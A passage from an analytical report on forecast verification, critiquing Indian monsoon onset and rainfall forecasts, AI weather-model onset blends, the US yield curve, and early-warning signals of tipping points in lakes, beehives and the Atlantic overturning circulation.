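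The Department acknowledged in its end-of-season summary that the onset forecast was "8-day early" (quoted in Business Standard, *2026 monsoon ends with nearly 13% rain deficit, worst since 2015*, 2026). The forecast and actual onset dates are nine days apart. The summary gives no cause for the miss.

Press reports at the time offered several causes:

- ABP Live blamed a cyclonic system over the Bay of Bengal, which would have drawn winds towards itself and weakened the flow to Kerala. It also relayed a statement from the Department that the monsoon winds had weakened and that a cyclonic circulation (a rotating area of wind, usually much weaker than a cyclone) persisted over the south Arabian Sea.
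- Kerala Kaumudi's *Monsoon delayed by a week, likely to hit Kerala on June 2* (2026) put an unexpected cyclonic circulation near Lakshadweep, the islands off Kerala's coast, and described it as a barrier to the westerly winds.
- Financial Express reported that weather scientists attributed the delay to weak winds.

Sharma (2026), writing for the private forecaster Skymet in *Where Have The Storms Gone*, casts doubt on the first of these explanations, noting that no cyclonic storm formed in Indian seas during the pre-monsoon season. A weaker circulation near Lakshadweep is still possible. The weak-wind explanation is nearly circular, since strong westerlies are part of the definition of onset.

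All these accounts concern the weather after 15 May, when the Department had already issued its forecast. They may explain why the monsoon came late, but not why the model predicted an early onset. Explaining the forecast would require the values of the six predictors in spring 2026 and their weights in the equation.

The miss may be due to chance. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the stated error of four days is their standard deviation, a miss of nine days or more should occur in about 2.4% of years. The chance of at least one in 22 years is then about 40%. Four days is a reasonable standard deviation, because the root mean square error from 2015 to 2026 was 3.8 days.

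The model may forecast monsoon onset too early when a strong El Niño is forming. Mint's *Will India's economy be in trouble if IMD's monsoon forecast proves accurate?* (2026) classes the El Niños of 2015 and 2023 as strong, and another El Niño was developing in 2026. In those three years, onset came 6, 4 and 9 days after the forecast date. In the other nine years of the table, the errors average zero.

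This El Niño hypothesis came from looking through twelve numbers, which is predictor screening on a small scale. Mint lists weak El Niño events in 2009 and 2018, yet the Department counts its 2009 forecast as correct and got the exact date in 2018, which is evidence against a simple El Niño effect. A forecaster could test the hypothesis properly by publishing a correction for strong El Niño years now and applying it when the next one comes, though collecting even two or three cases may take a decade.

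### The Potsdam real-time record

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research group behind the tipping-element method has also published forecasts in advance. It claims that its forecasts for the Eastern Ghats were successful every year from 2016 to 2024. As in its hindcasts, it counts a forecast as successful if the monsoon began within seven days of the forecast date.

If climatology keeps its 1965–2015 success rate of 75%, its chance of succeeding nine times in a row is 0.75⁹, or about 0.075. Nine successes in a row are more persuasive than the first four years were, but it would take two more to meet the usual 5% threshold.

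The claimed record is some evidence for the method. If the method's true success rate were 90%, the probability of nine successes in a row would be 0.39, about five times the probability for climatology. But the method succeeded in only 73% of years in its hindcasts, and at that rate the probability of nine in a row is about 0.06. The method may have improved since the hindcasts, the run may have been luck, or the onsets in those nine years may have been easy to forecast.

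The Kerala record shows how easy onsets can be to forecast over such a period. From 2016 to 2024, every onset there fell within seven days of 1 June, so forecasting 1 June every year would also have succeeded nine times out of nine. The Eastern Ghats may have had more variable onsets in those years, and the 75% rate doesn't show whether they did because it comes from an earlier period. The right comparison is how often the average date would have succeeded there in the same nine years.

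Comparing the size of the errors would be better still, because a method that was two days off every year and one that was seven days off would both have a perfect record under the present rule. With forecast and observed dates for each year, an outsider could calculate the average error and compare it with climatology's, provided the group had fixed its definition of onset in advance. Until that is done, the nine successes are mild evidence of skill, and they don't show that the tipping-element method beats the Department's regression.

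### Rainfall: the 2002 drought and lost skill

The Department also forecasts total rainfall over India from June to September, as a percentage of the long-period average, now 868.6 millimetres. It issues a first forecast in April and an update around the end of May.

The Department's best-known failure came in 2002. It had forecast rainfall at 101% of the average, but rainfall was 20.9% below average, according to Financial Express' *Weakest monsoon in a decade ends with 12.6% rain deficit* (2026). The Department had used the model since 1988, and India had no drought between then and 2002, so the model's record could look good without being evidence that it could forecast one. The Department introduced new models the following year.

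Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Indian monsoon rainfall prediction in the context of recent global warming*, found that the official forecasts of Indian monsoon rainfall for 1989–2012 had little skill. They attribute this to nonstationarity. They argue that El Niño events centred in the central Pacific and spring changes in air pressure over Asia and the Pacific became more important to the monsoon, and that the forecasting models did not capture these new sources of predictability.

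They built an equation from predictors that reflect the changes, and report a correlation of 0.51 between its forecasts and observed rainfall in the same 24 years. This supports their explanation, but the forecasts are hindcasts, and the researchers already knew which years the official models had forecast poorly, so the correlation may include some artificial skill.

Screening many candidate predictors could also produce a model that fits the past and then fails, because some will match past rainfall by coincidence. Such a predictor should stop working as soon as forecasters start to use it, whereas one that the climate has made outdated should work for some years first. Both problems probably contributed, but the Department has replaced its rainfall model several times, so there are too few forecasts from each version to tell the two explanations apart.

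### Rainfall forecasts since 2001

According to Mint, the updated forecast has differed from actual rainfall by no more than 5% of the average in 13 of the 24 seasons since 2001, or 54%. Mint describes this as evidence of improving accuracy, but the rate needs to be compared with a baseline. India's seasonal rainfall has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of its average. If rainfall follows a bell curve, forecasting the average every year would be that close about 38% of the time. The Department did better, but a method with a 38% success rate would still succeed in at least 13 of 24 seasons about 8% of the time.

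The average error is less encouraging, at 7.5% from 2016 to 2021 according to Business Standard. Always forecasting average rainfall would give an error of about 8% in the long run. Hindustan Times' *How to read IMD's 2026 monsoon forecast* (2026) puts the error at around 4–5% in La Niña and neutral years and 9–10% in El Niño years, with some improvement since 2009. The forecasts have therefore been least accurate when drought is most likely and users need them most.

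The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were much closer. In 2025 the Department forecast 106% in its update and rainfall came to 108%, as SANDRP's *SW Monsoon 2025 district wise rainfall in India* (2025) records. In 2026, with El Niño expected, it forecast 92% in April and 90%, plus or minus 4%, in May. Rainfall came to 87.4%. The May forecast missed by 2.6 percentage points, whereas always forecasting 100% would have missed by 12.6.

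Business Standard calls the 2.6% error a big improvement on the 7.5% average. The 2026 forecast was good, but it will take more seasons to tell whether the method has improved, because even a method with an average error of 7.5% will have some good years.

The May forecast also gave probabilities, including a 60% chance of a deficient season, defined as less than 90% of average rainfall, according to Down To Earth's *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (2026). The season was deficient, so the forecast's Brier score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Four of the 25 seasons from 2001 to 2025 were deficient, and a forecast of that frequency, 16%, would have scored 0.71.

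A fairer baseline would account for El Niño, which forecasters already expected before the season. Fewer than half of past El Niños brought deficient rainfall, so someone relying only on that record might have forecast a 45% chance of deficient rainfall, which scores 0.30. The Department still did better, but most of its advantage over the 16% forecast came from knowing that El Niño was coming.

The regional forecasts from May 2026 were much worse than the national one:

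| Region | Forecast, % of average | Rainfall, % of average |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest India | Below 92 | 94 |
| Central India | Below 94 | 97 |
| South Peninsula | Below 94 | 76 |
| Northeast India | 94–106 | 74 |

Only the forecast for the South Peninsula was in the right range. The largest error was in the northeast, where the Department expected normal rain and the region had its driest season since 1901. Northwestern and central India had more rain than forecast, which partly offset the shortfall in the northeast. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025. The national forecast was close, but SANDRP lists rainfall in northwestern India at 127% of average, against a forecast of 108%.

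An accurate national total helps a finance ministry estimate food prices across the country. But a farmer in Assam, in the northeast, who relied on the 2026 forecast would have expected a normal season and got the worst on record. If the Department judges its method only by the national total, it may consider the model accurate when regional errors happened to cancel out.

### The yield curve before US recessions

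The yield curve, which compares the interest rates on government debt of different lengths, is a recession precursor that also has a real-time record. Lenders usually want a higher rate for ten years than for three months. The curve is inverted when the ten-year rate is lower, which often means the central bank has raised short-term rates and investors expect it to cut them as the economy weakens.

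The yield curve inverted about five to sixteen months before each of the eight US recessions from 1969 to 2020. It also inverted in 1966 without a recession, so eight of the nine inversions preceded one. However, a pandemic caused the 2020 recession, and bond investors could not have foreseen the pandemic in 2019.

The curve inverted again in late October 2022 and stayed inverted almost continuously until December 2024. In spring 2023, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model, which uses this gap between interest rates, estimated about a 70% chance of a recession a year later. No recession had begun by spring 2024, 18 months after the inversion started. Judged by the timing of the earlier cases, this was a false alarm, which lowers the record from eight out of nine (89%) to eight out of ten (80%).

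Even 80% is far above the baseline. Between 1966 and 2022, a recession began within 18 months of a randomly chosen date about 20% of the time. However, economists adopted this predictor in the late 1980s, when they already knew about the earlier recessions. Only five of the ten inversions have come since then, and four of those preceded a recession, or three if the 2020 recession doesn't count as a success.

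The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, can take a year or more to announce that one has begun. It announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. This delay can become a reason to leave a failed forecast open. Counting a recession that began in late 2026 as a success would mean accepting a lead time of four years from the inversion of the yield curve, more than twice the longest seen before.

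## Local onset forecasts from weather models and pooled records

The Kerala forecast gives one date for all of India. It is of little use to a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, more than a thousand kilometres to the north, because onset dates in Kerala correlate little with those in the rest of the country. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives weekly probabilities of local onset for squares of two degrees of latitude and longitude, roughly 200 kilometres across. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the system's forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

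The forecasts predict the start of rain that a farmer can plant by. Onset is the first day of the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell at that place. A spell doesn't count if a ten-day period with less than 5 millimetres of rain follows within 30 days, because that could kill the crop. Aitken and colleagues also ignore any rain before the India Meteorological Department declares onset over Kerala, since farmers in focus groups generally did not regard April or May rain as the monsoon.

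### What the farmer already knows

Suppose onset at some place has a 10% chance of coming in the first week of June, and a 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% chance in each of the next four weeks. Ordinary climatology always gives the fourth week a 25% chance. But if three weeks pass without onset, only the last two weeks remain, which together had a 40% chance. The chance of onset in the fourth week is then 25/40, or 62.5%.

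Aitken and colleagues call their conditional climatology the "evolving-expectations" model. They build it from 124 years of rain-gauge data by centring a small bell curve on each past onset date and averaging the curves. This smoothing matters most late in the season, when few past years remain without an onset and the raw frequencies would be erratic.

In one grid square at about 18°N, ordinary climatology gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. Conditional climatology, which counts only the years when the rains had not arrived by that date, gives 42%. Onset therefore comes after 26 June in about 21% of years there (9% divided by 42%).

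Whether a forecast looks useful can depend on the baseline. Suppose a weather model gives a 30% chance of onset for that week, and onset follows in 42% of such cases. The model's expected Brier score is 0.258, compared with 0.353 for ordinary climatology and 0.244 for conditional climatology. Its skill is 0.27 against the first baseline and −0.06 against the second. A farmer who relied on the model would be worse informed than one who knew the local history and knew that it had not yet rained.

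Some farmers would combine the 30% with their own knowledge, but others would take it at face value. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that no one should send out forecasts that can't beat conditional climatology. This seems the right standard for any event that people can see has not happened yet, but much of the forecasting literature uses an easier one.

They also argue for sending probabilities instead of a single date, because the forecaster doesn't know how much risk each family can take. A family with an outside wage might plant despite a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start, while a family that lives off the crop might wait.

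### Choosing the weather models

A monsoon region has only one onset a year, so onset dates provide few training examples. AI weather models avoid much of this shortage by learning from other data. Most train on reanalyses, learning to predict the state of the global atmosphere from its state about six hours earlier, and a year contains about 1,460 such steps. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step. These simulations include rain over India.

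Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six of these models alongside IFS, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They started forecasts twice a week from early May each year. Researchers often start hindcasts a fixed time before a known onset, which gives a model few chances to raise a false alarm.

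The benchmark uses a simpler definition of onset, the first sufficiently wet spell after 2 June (the median onset date for Kerala). It doesn't check for a later dry spell because that would require another 30 days of rainfall forecasts, which the models can't provide. The cut-off date removes about 74% of false onsets, but it also excludes any genuine onset before June.

In 2019–2024, at lead times of up to 15 days, most models' average error in forecasting the onset was about two days smaller than climatology's in India's core monsoon zone, a largely rain-fed farming region. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as accurate as climatology or worse. Six years provide only six onsets per place, which Masiwal and colleagues say is too few for a definitive ranking. They therefore added 1965–1978, which predates the training data of the models they could run. The models' skill relative to climatology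 then looked higher, mainly because climatology's average error was about a day larger over the longer period.

Practical constraints settled much of the choice for 2025:

- FuXi-S2S was out because its developers had not published the model, so nobody else could run it on current weather.
- GraphCast lacked skill at lead times of several weeks.
- FuXi sometimes went a whole summer without forecasting an onset.
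- GenCast did well but needed about 100 times as much computing as the others, which made it too slow to test over many years.

That left AIFS, the European Centre's AI model, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for the large-scale flow with a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. The two were a sensible choice among models of similar quality. In the benchmark, Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best across all measures and regions, and that IFS had a higher Brier skill than NeuralGCM over lead times of 1 to 30 days. These results do not support the announcement by the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation, that AIFS and NeuralGCM "consistently outperformed" other AI and conventional models.

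The benchmark also used ordinary climatology as its baseline. Aitken and colleagues found that conditional climatology performed better than NeuralGCM's raw probabilities. When the model gave onset a high probability, onset occurred less often than forecast. Correcting the probabilities helped, but conditional climatology was still better on some measures at longer lead times.

### Combining simulated rain with past onset dates

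The system therefore blends the two kinds of information. A simplified version for a single week shows how:

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(c / (1 − c)) + b × R

Here c is the conditional climatology, R is how far the simulated five-day rainfall exceeds the local threshold, b is a weight estimated from past years, and p is the blended probability of onset. If the simulated rain exceeds the threshold by 30 millimetres, b is 0.05, and conditional climatology gives 20%, the blended probability is 53%. Early in the season, when conditional climatology gives only 5%, the same simulated rain gives a blended probability of 19%, because a wet spell then is more likely to be a false start.

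The weight can also depend on lead time. Rain simulated four weeks ahead is much less reliable, so b might be only 0.01. The same 30 millimetres would then raise the probability from 20% to 25%, and the forecast would stay close to conditional climatology. An average with one fixed weight for each model cannot adjust in this way.

The full version is a multinomial logistic regression, which extends the equation to five outcomes whose probabilities add up to one: onset in week one, two, three or four, or later. For each week, the inputs are conditional climatology, the wettest five days and the driest ten days simulated by each of the two models, and products of the first three of these (conditional climatology and the two wet-spell values). With nine inputs for each of four weeks, plus a constant, each of the four weekly outcomes has 37 coefficients, or 148 in all. This is a lot to estimate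 from 25 seasons, even with 32 squares and several forecasts per season, so a close fit to those seasons would mean little without tests on other years.

The blend also accounts for the dry-spell condition without forecasting it directly. The regression estimates from past years how often a simulated wet spell at a given point in the season turned out to be the real onset. A direct forecast of the condition would require a 60-day rain forecast for an onset 30 days away.

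Weather models may have some ability to detect false onsets directly. Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, tested the same seven models and found positive skill in the core monsoon zone. Forecasts of whether a false onset would happen were good up to ten days ahead and weaker from 11 to 30 days. The models were again overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

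### Three tests of the blend

Aitken and colleagues evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the area under the ROC curve and the ranked probability score, which is like the Brier score but takes near misses into account. If onset comes in week three, a forecast that favoured week two scores better on this measure than one that favoured week one.

The main test was cross-validation on 2000–2024, leaving out one year at a time. Across all four weeks, the blend improved on ordinary climatology by 5–10% in the Brier score and 20–25% in the ranked probability score, and its area under the ROC curve was 3 to 5 percentage points higher. The blend was most accurate one week ahead, when its Brier score was about 25% better than ordinary climatology's and about 15% better than conditional climatology's. Much of the apparent gain over ordinary climatology came from knowing that the rains had not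 started. The advantage over conditional climatology shrank with lead time but lasted to week four.

These scores may be somewhat too high. Both weather models were trained on most of the years scored, and AIFS on all of them up to 2022. Aitken and colleagues also chose the final form of the regression by its results in those same years, without nested validation to correct for this. They expect the bias to be small, because they compared few versions and Masiwal and colleagues found no sign that the weather models did significantly better in their training years.

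The 1965–1978 test is cleaner than the main test because the researchers fitted the blend to 2000–2024 and applied it to years outside both weather models' training data. The gains were smaller, and the blend beat conditional climatology only up to three weeks ahead. Part of the drop may come from poorer starting data, since weather satellites were not yet supplying the measurements that later forecasts use, and part may come from artificial skill in the main test. The 1965–1978 test is not fully independent, because the researchers also used those years to help choose the weather models. It is still the best evidence that the blend adds skill in years it was not fitted to.

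In the main test, which covered 2000–2024, the blend beat every fixed-weight average of the two weather models and conditional climatology, even when the weights were chosen afterwards to favour the average. But in 1965–1978, the best such average had a slightly better ranked probability score than the blend.

Aitken and colleagues also tested conditional climatology with fewer past years of data. It became less accurate on its own, but the blend's accuracy barely fell. This is encouraging for regions with short rain records, such as parts of East Africa, though the regression still needs past onsets to estimate its weights.

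### The 2025 season

The third test used real-time forecasts, which the researchers publicly archived as they produced them. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May 2025, eight days early, then stopped advancing on 29 May for more than two weeks. A farmer further north who heard about the early start could easily have planted too soon.

The blend's Brier score and ranked probability score were both about 20% better than ordinary climatology's that year, and its area under the ROC curve was 20 points higher. It also beat conditional climatology on all three measures. But the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, and its skill looked higher because climatology was less accurate than usual. In 2000–2024 ordinary climatology had a Brier score of 0.583 (the score adds up the errors for all the weeks in a forecast). A blend that scores 0.54 has a skill of 7% relative to that. If climatology's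 score worsens to 0.675 in an unusual year, a blend with the same score of 0.54 has a skill of 20%.

The individual weather models did reproduce the pause. Masiwal and colleagues ran both from the conditions of 20 May, and both simulated heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks over much of central India. Their average errors over the season, in days, show how quickly the advantage faded:

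| Lead time | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 16–30 days | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

Forecasts went out for 28 of the 32 squares. The southernmost squares got none because the monsoon had already passed them. In seven of the 28, the planting rains had begun before the first message, so farmers there got their forecasts too late, and the evaluation covers at most 21 squares.

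### Why many places are not many cases

One pause in the monsoon delayed the rains across much of the region, so the 21 squares are not 21 independent tests. A model would do well or badly in most of them depending on whether it simulated the pause.

The earlier calculation for ten districts applies here too. If ρ is the correlation between a method's advantage over the baseline at any two places in the same year, then n places are worth this many independent ones:

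n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many places the forecaster adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Places in one season | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 3,196 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 21 places to 3,196 adds almost no independent information. The 25 seasons of the main test, with 32 squares each, would provide only as much information as about 48 independent cases, instead of 800. This estimate is rough because it uses a single value of ρ, while the true correlation is probably lower between distant squares than between neighbours. Repeated forecasts for the same square add even less information than extra squares, because they all concern one onset.

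Aitken and colleagues were right to leave out whole years in cross-validation. If they had left out one square at a time, the training data would have included neighbouring squares from the same season, which contain much of the information needed to predict onset in the missing square.

One winning season is weak evidence by the sign test. A forecast with no real advantage would win five in a row about 3% of the time. The 2025 result deserves a little more weight than the test gives it, because the season was unusual and a forecast built only on past dates could not have anticipated the pause.

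The benefit to farmers is even harder to measure from one season. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a forecast that gives an 80% chance of flooding. If the flood doesn't come, a trial would record only what the farmers spent on precautions, however many farmers took part. They propose counting how many farmers change a decision because of the forecast. But people also change their plans because of bad forecasts, so this count indicates a benefit only if the probabilities are reliable, and checking that takes many seasons.

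The economist Michael Kremer, one of the project's leaders, estimated in the institute's announcement that such forecasts likely earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. But the researchers had not yet surveyed farmers on whether they had read the messages or acted on them.

### The block forecasts of 2026

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own local system, covering 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one Union territory. According to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026), it issues probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Its definition of onset also requires five days of continuous rain with no long dry spell in the following 30 days. According to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15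 states* (2026), the Department had previously forecast the onset date for Kerala and then tracked the monsoon's progress, but had not given a date for each district or block.

The new system closely resembles the 2025 one in design, but Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level* reports that the Department developed it with two other Indian government institutes, using AI models, longer-range forecasts and statistical techniques. The tests of the 2025 blend therefore support the general approach more than they support these particular forecasts. Blocks are also far smaller than the squares in those tests, so neighbouring blocks will get nearly the same forecast unless the new system has reliable information at that scale.

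At the launch, the science minister said the model's error was about four days, the same figure the Department gives for its Kerala forecast. It's unclear what a four-day error means for a forecast that gives weekly probabilities. Judging by the weather models' errors in 2025, it would be unimpressive for a forecast made one week ahead and very good for one made four weeks ahead.

The 2026 season would have been a demanding test. After the late start in Kerala, the monsoon ran seven to ten days behind schedule over Maharashtra, Gujarat, Madhya Pradesh, Chhattisgarh and Odisha (Kumari, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 Ends 13% Below Normal, Fourth-Lowest Since 2001*). Central India got half its normal rain in June. The monsoon then caught up and covered the whole country by 9 July, one day later than normal.

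As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published score for the block forecasts. The 2.6% error that Business Standard reported for the 2026 season is for the national rainfall total, not local onset dates. A useful verification would publish the probabilities issued each Wednesday and score them against conditional climatology for the same blocks, separately for each week of lead time. Ordinary climatology would be a poor baseline for 2026 because the monsoon ran so late that almost any forecast that accounted for the delay would have beaten it.

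## Tests of slowing-down signals: lakes, bee colonies and the Atlantic circulation

In theory, early-warning signals such as rising variance and autocorrelation should work even for a system that no one has seen shift. Ecologists can test this by deliberately pushing a lake into a new state, or by monitoring many lakes or bee colonies and counting the alarms in those that never shift.

### A shift made on purpose

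*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on two neighbouring lakes. Largemouth bass, which eat small fish, already dominated one lake, and the researchers left it alone. The other, Peter Lake, had 39 adult bass but was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The researchers added 12 bass to Peter Lake in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had about 1,300 young ones. A year later, its small fish, zooplankton and algae were at levels similar to those in the other lake.

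Each day the researchers computed the variance, autocorrelation and recovery rate of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, over the previous 28 days. In July 2009 the recovery rate in Peter Lake fell almost to zero and the autocorrelation came close to one. Variance was high for most of that summer, at times far above the level in the untouched lake. The food web finished changing more than a year later.

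The two lakes gave one correct warning and no false alarms. This result deserves more weight than its small sample suggests, because a model of Peter Lake published in 2008 had predicted such signals, so the researchers did not pick them after seeing the data. The second lake had the same weather but gave no warning, so weather is unlikely to have caused the signals.

The lead time is less useful than it sounds because it runs to the end of the transition, and the bass were already multiplying when the signals appeared. A lake manager would have learned of a change in progress, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped it. Carpenter and colleagues also designed the experiment to make detection easy, with a slow push, frequent measurements and an untouched lake for comparison. Carpenter cautions in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning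 signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

### Nine lakes watched for decades

Routine monitoring data provide a harder test. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) collected long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. They first checked which lakes had gone through a critical transition, meaning a jump between two stable states at a saddle-node bifurcation. A lake qualified only if its plankton jumped over time, jumped at a matching point as temperature and nutrients changed, and clustered around two separate levels.

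O'Brien and colleagues checked the plant and animal plankton of each lake separately, and only four of the 18 cases qualified. Earlier researchers had reported regime shifts in four of the nine lakes. One of these, Lake Mendota, did not qualify, while Lake Monona did, although no one had reported a shift there. The team acknowledges that observations alone can't prove that a bifurcation occurred, so even the four qualifying cases are best guesses.

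They then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Most signals did no better than chance. Signals that combined several kinds of plankton did slightly better than those based on one, and a neural network trained on simulated transitions did poorly.

The researchers tried up to 16 combinations of ways to remove trends and seasons, and chose those that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that shifted. This favoured the signals, though it may also have produced more false alarms. The 44 series appear to come from only four plankton communities, so they contain much less information than 44 separate transitions would. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on these signals in ordinary lake monitoring, but we can learn little from it about how often they precede a true bifurcation.

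The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes shallow lakes as the ecosystem where theory gives the most reason to expect slowing down. But *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis that rarely detected threshold responses in real ecosystems. If most abrupt changes in lakes are not bifurcations, a method designed to detect an approaching bifurcation will miss them, however good the data are.

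### When the lake's equation is known

A forecaster with a good model of the lake might hope to do better. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, tested this on a simulated lake with the equation

X(next year) = X − bX + X^q/(1 + X^q) + a

X is the phosphorus in the water and a is the pollution added each year. The lake loses a share b of its phosphorus, and the fraction in the middle is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. Once phosphorus passes a critical level, this return keeps the lake turbid even if pollution stops.

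Singh and colleagues gave four estimation methods the correct equation but not the true values of its parameters b and q, which the methods had to learn from noisy yearly measurements of phosphorus. All four learned fastest near the transition, which leaves little time to prevent it. One method's estimate of the probability of a shift approached the true value only after the measurements showed a strong sign of the shift.

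The equation suggests why. At X = 0.1, the return from the sediment is about 0.010 if q is 2 and 0.001 if q is 3. Measurement error can easily hide this difference of 0.009. At X = 0.5, the values are 0.20 and 0.11, and the difference is ten times as large. Data from a clean lake therefore reveal little about the process that will later tip it, and the same is likely true of any system whose feedback is weak until it is close to the threshold.

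### Alarms in ten beehives

Honey-bee colonies infested with *Varroa* mites can die within a year or two. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether temperature could give a warning, using records from ten hives in northern Italy. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so unsteady temperatures might reveal a weakening colony. All five colonies treated for mites in 2018 survived, while four of the five untreated colonies collapsed.

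Sensors in the hives recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but also in those that survived. With daily averages, the area under the ROC curve was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With the 20-minute data, the figures were 0.53 and 0.38. A falling average temperature scored highest on both datasets, at 0.57 and 0.66. Four collapses and six survivals give only 24 pairs to compare, so an indicator with no predictive value would score about 0.66 or more in roughly a quarter of such experiments.

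Proverbio and colleagues also list the date on which average temperature, the best indicator, would have triggered a lasting alarm in each hive. The table shows the total number of these alarms and the number before 10 October, since most hives cool in mid-October anyway.

| Temperature data | Period | Alarms in 4 colonies that collapsed | Alarms in 6 colonies that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily average | Whole season | 2 | 6 |
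| Daily average | Before 10 October | 2 | 2 |
| Every 20 minutes | Whole season | 4 | 6 |
| Every 20 minutes | Before 10 October | 3 | 4 |

With the 20-minute data, every colony set off an alarm, so the alarm could not distinguish colonies that would die from those that would survive. Leaving out the late alarms barely helps, since three of the seven colonies with an early alarm collapsed (43%), compared with four of all ten (40%). The alarm threshold was also set using these same ten hives, which should have made the results look better than they would elsewhere. Predicting collapse for every untreated colony and survival for every treated one, without using the temperatures, would have been right for nine of the ten.

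The failure has several possible causes. Temperature is a poor measure of the number of bees, since some colonies shrank for weeks while their hives stayed warm. The random disturbances were also persistent, which can hide slowing down or look like it. Finally, three models of a colony lead to a transcritical bifurcation, in which the healthy state shrinks gradually to nothing as more foraging bees die. This would help explain why the plain average did better than variance.

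Detecting the slowdown also takes longer than the single season a beekeeper has. In the simplest of these models, the recovery rate falls only from 0.078 to 0.056 per day as the death rate of foragers approaches the critical value. By the approximate formula given earlier, √(2λ/T), a year of data gives each of these rates a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the decline. In simulations by Proverbio and colleagues, one-year records gave no lasting significant signal however often they sampled, and it took about 1,600 days of data for one to appear.

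Ten colonies are too few to rule out a modest signal. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an imperfect alarm a month ahead could be useful if it allowed preventive action. That is reasonable, but a beekeeper could instead treat every hive for mites in August.

### How a temperature record became a collapse date

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, and they have never recorded a collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, nevertheless estimated when it will collapse. They worked in six steps:

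1. They took monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 for the subpolar North Atlantic, where a weaker circulation should leave the water cooler. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the global average change, so that what remained would mainly reflect the circulation.
2. They assumed that this series follows the saddle-node equation, with the condition μ constant at first and then rising in a straight line to zero.
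3. They computed variance and autocorrelation in a moving 50-year window. From about 1970 on (the middle of the window), both were above the range expected of a stable system.
4. They estimated the recovery rate λ in each window. In their version of the equation, λ² = −4Aμ, where A is a constant, so a straight line through λ² shows when μ reaches zero. The best fit had the rise starting in 1924 and reaching zero in 2057.
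5. They also fitted the equation directly to the monthly data, choosing the values that made the observed record most probable. This gave 2065.
6. They simulated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted equation and estimated a date from each. The middle 95% of these dates ran from 2037 to 2109.

The last step measures how much the date would vary by chance if the equation were right. It does not account for the equation being wrong, the temperatures being a poor measure of the circulation, or the forcing changing course. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are involved. They also note that random disturbances could tip the circulation before μ reaches zero, and that the collapse might be only partial.

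The step with the most influence on the date may be the subtraction in the first one. Earlier researchers had subtracted the global average change once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen repeated the analysis with different multiples:

| Multiple of global change subtracted | Estimated date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

With a multiple of one, the estimated date is 58 years later than the main estimate and falls outside its 95% range. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen chose two because a multiple of 1.95 gave the best match to a separate reconstruction of the circulation for 1957–2004. But that reconstruction covers less than a third of the temperature record and mostly shows a single decline, so it does not firmly settle the choice.

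### What is recovering?

The fitted values raise another doubt. In 1924, −Aμ was 2.34 per year squared, which gives a recovery rate of 2√2.34, or about 3.1 per year, so half of a disturbance disappears in under three months. By 2020 the fitted rate has fallen to 1.6 per year, and half of a disturbance takes about five months to disappear.

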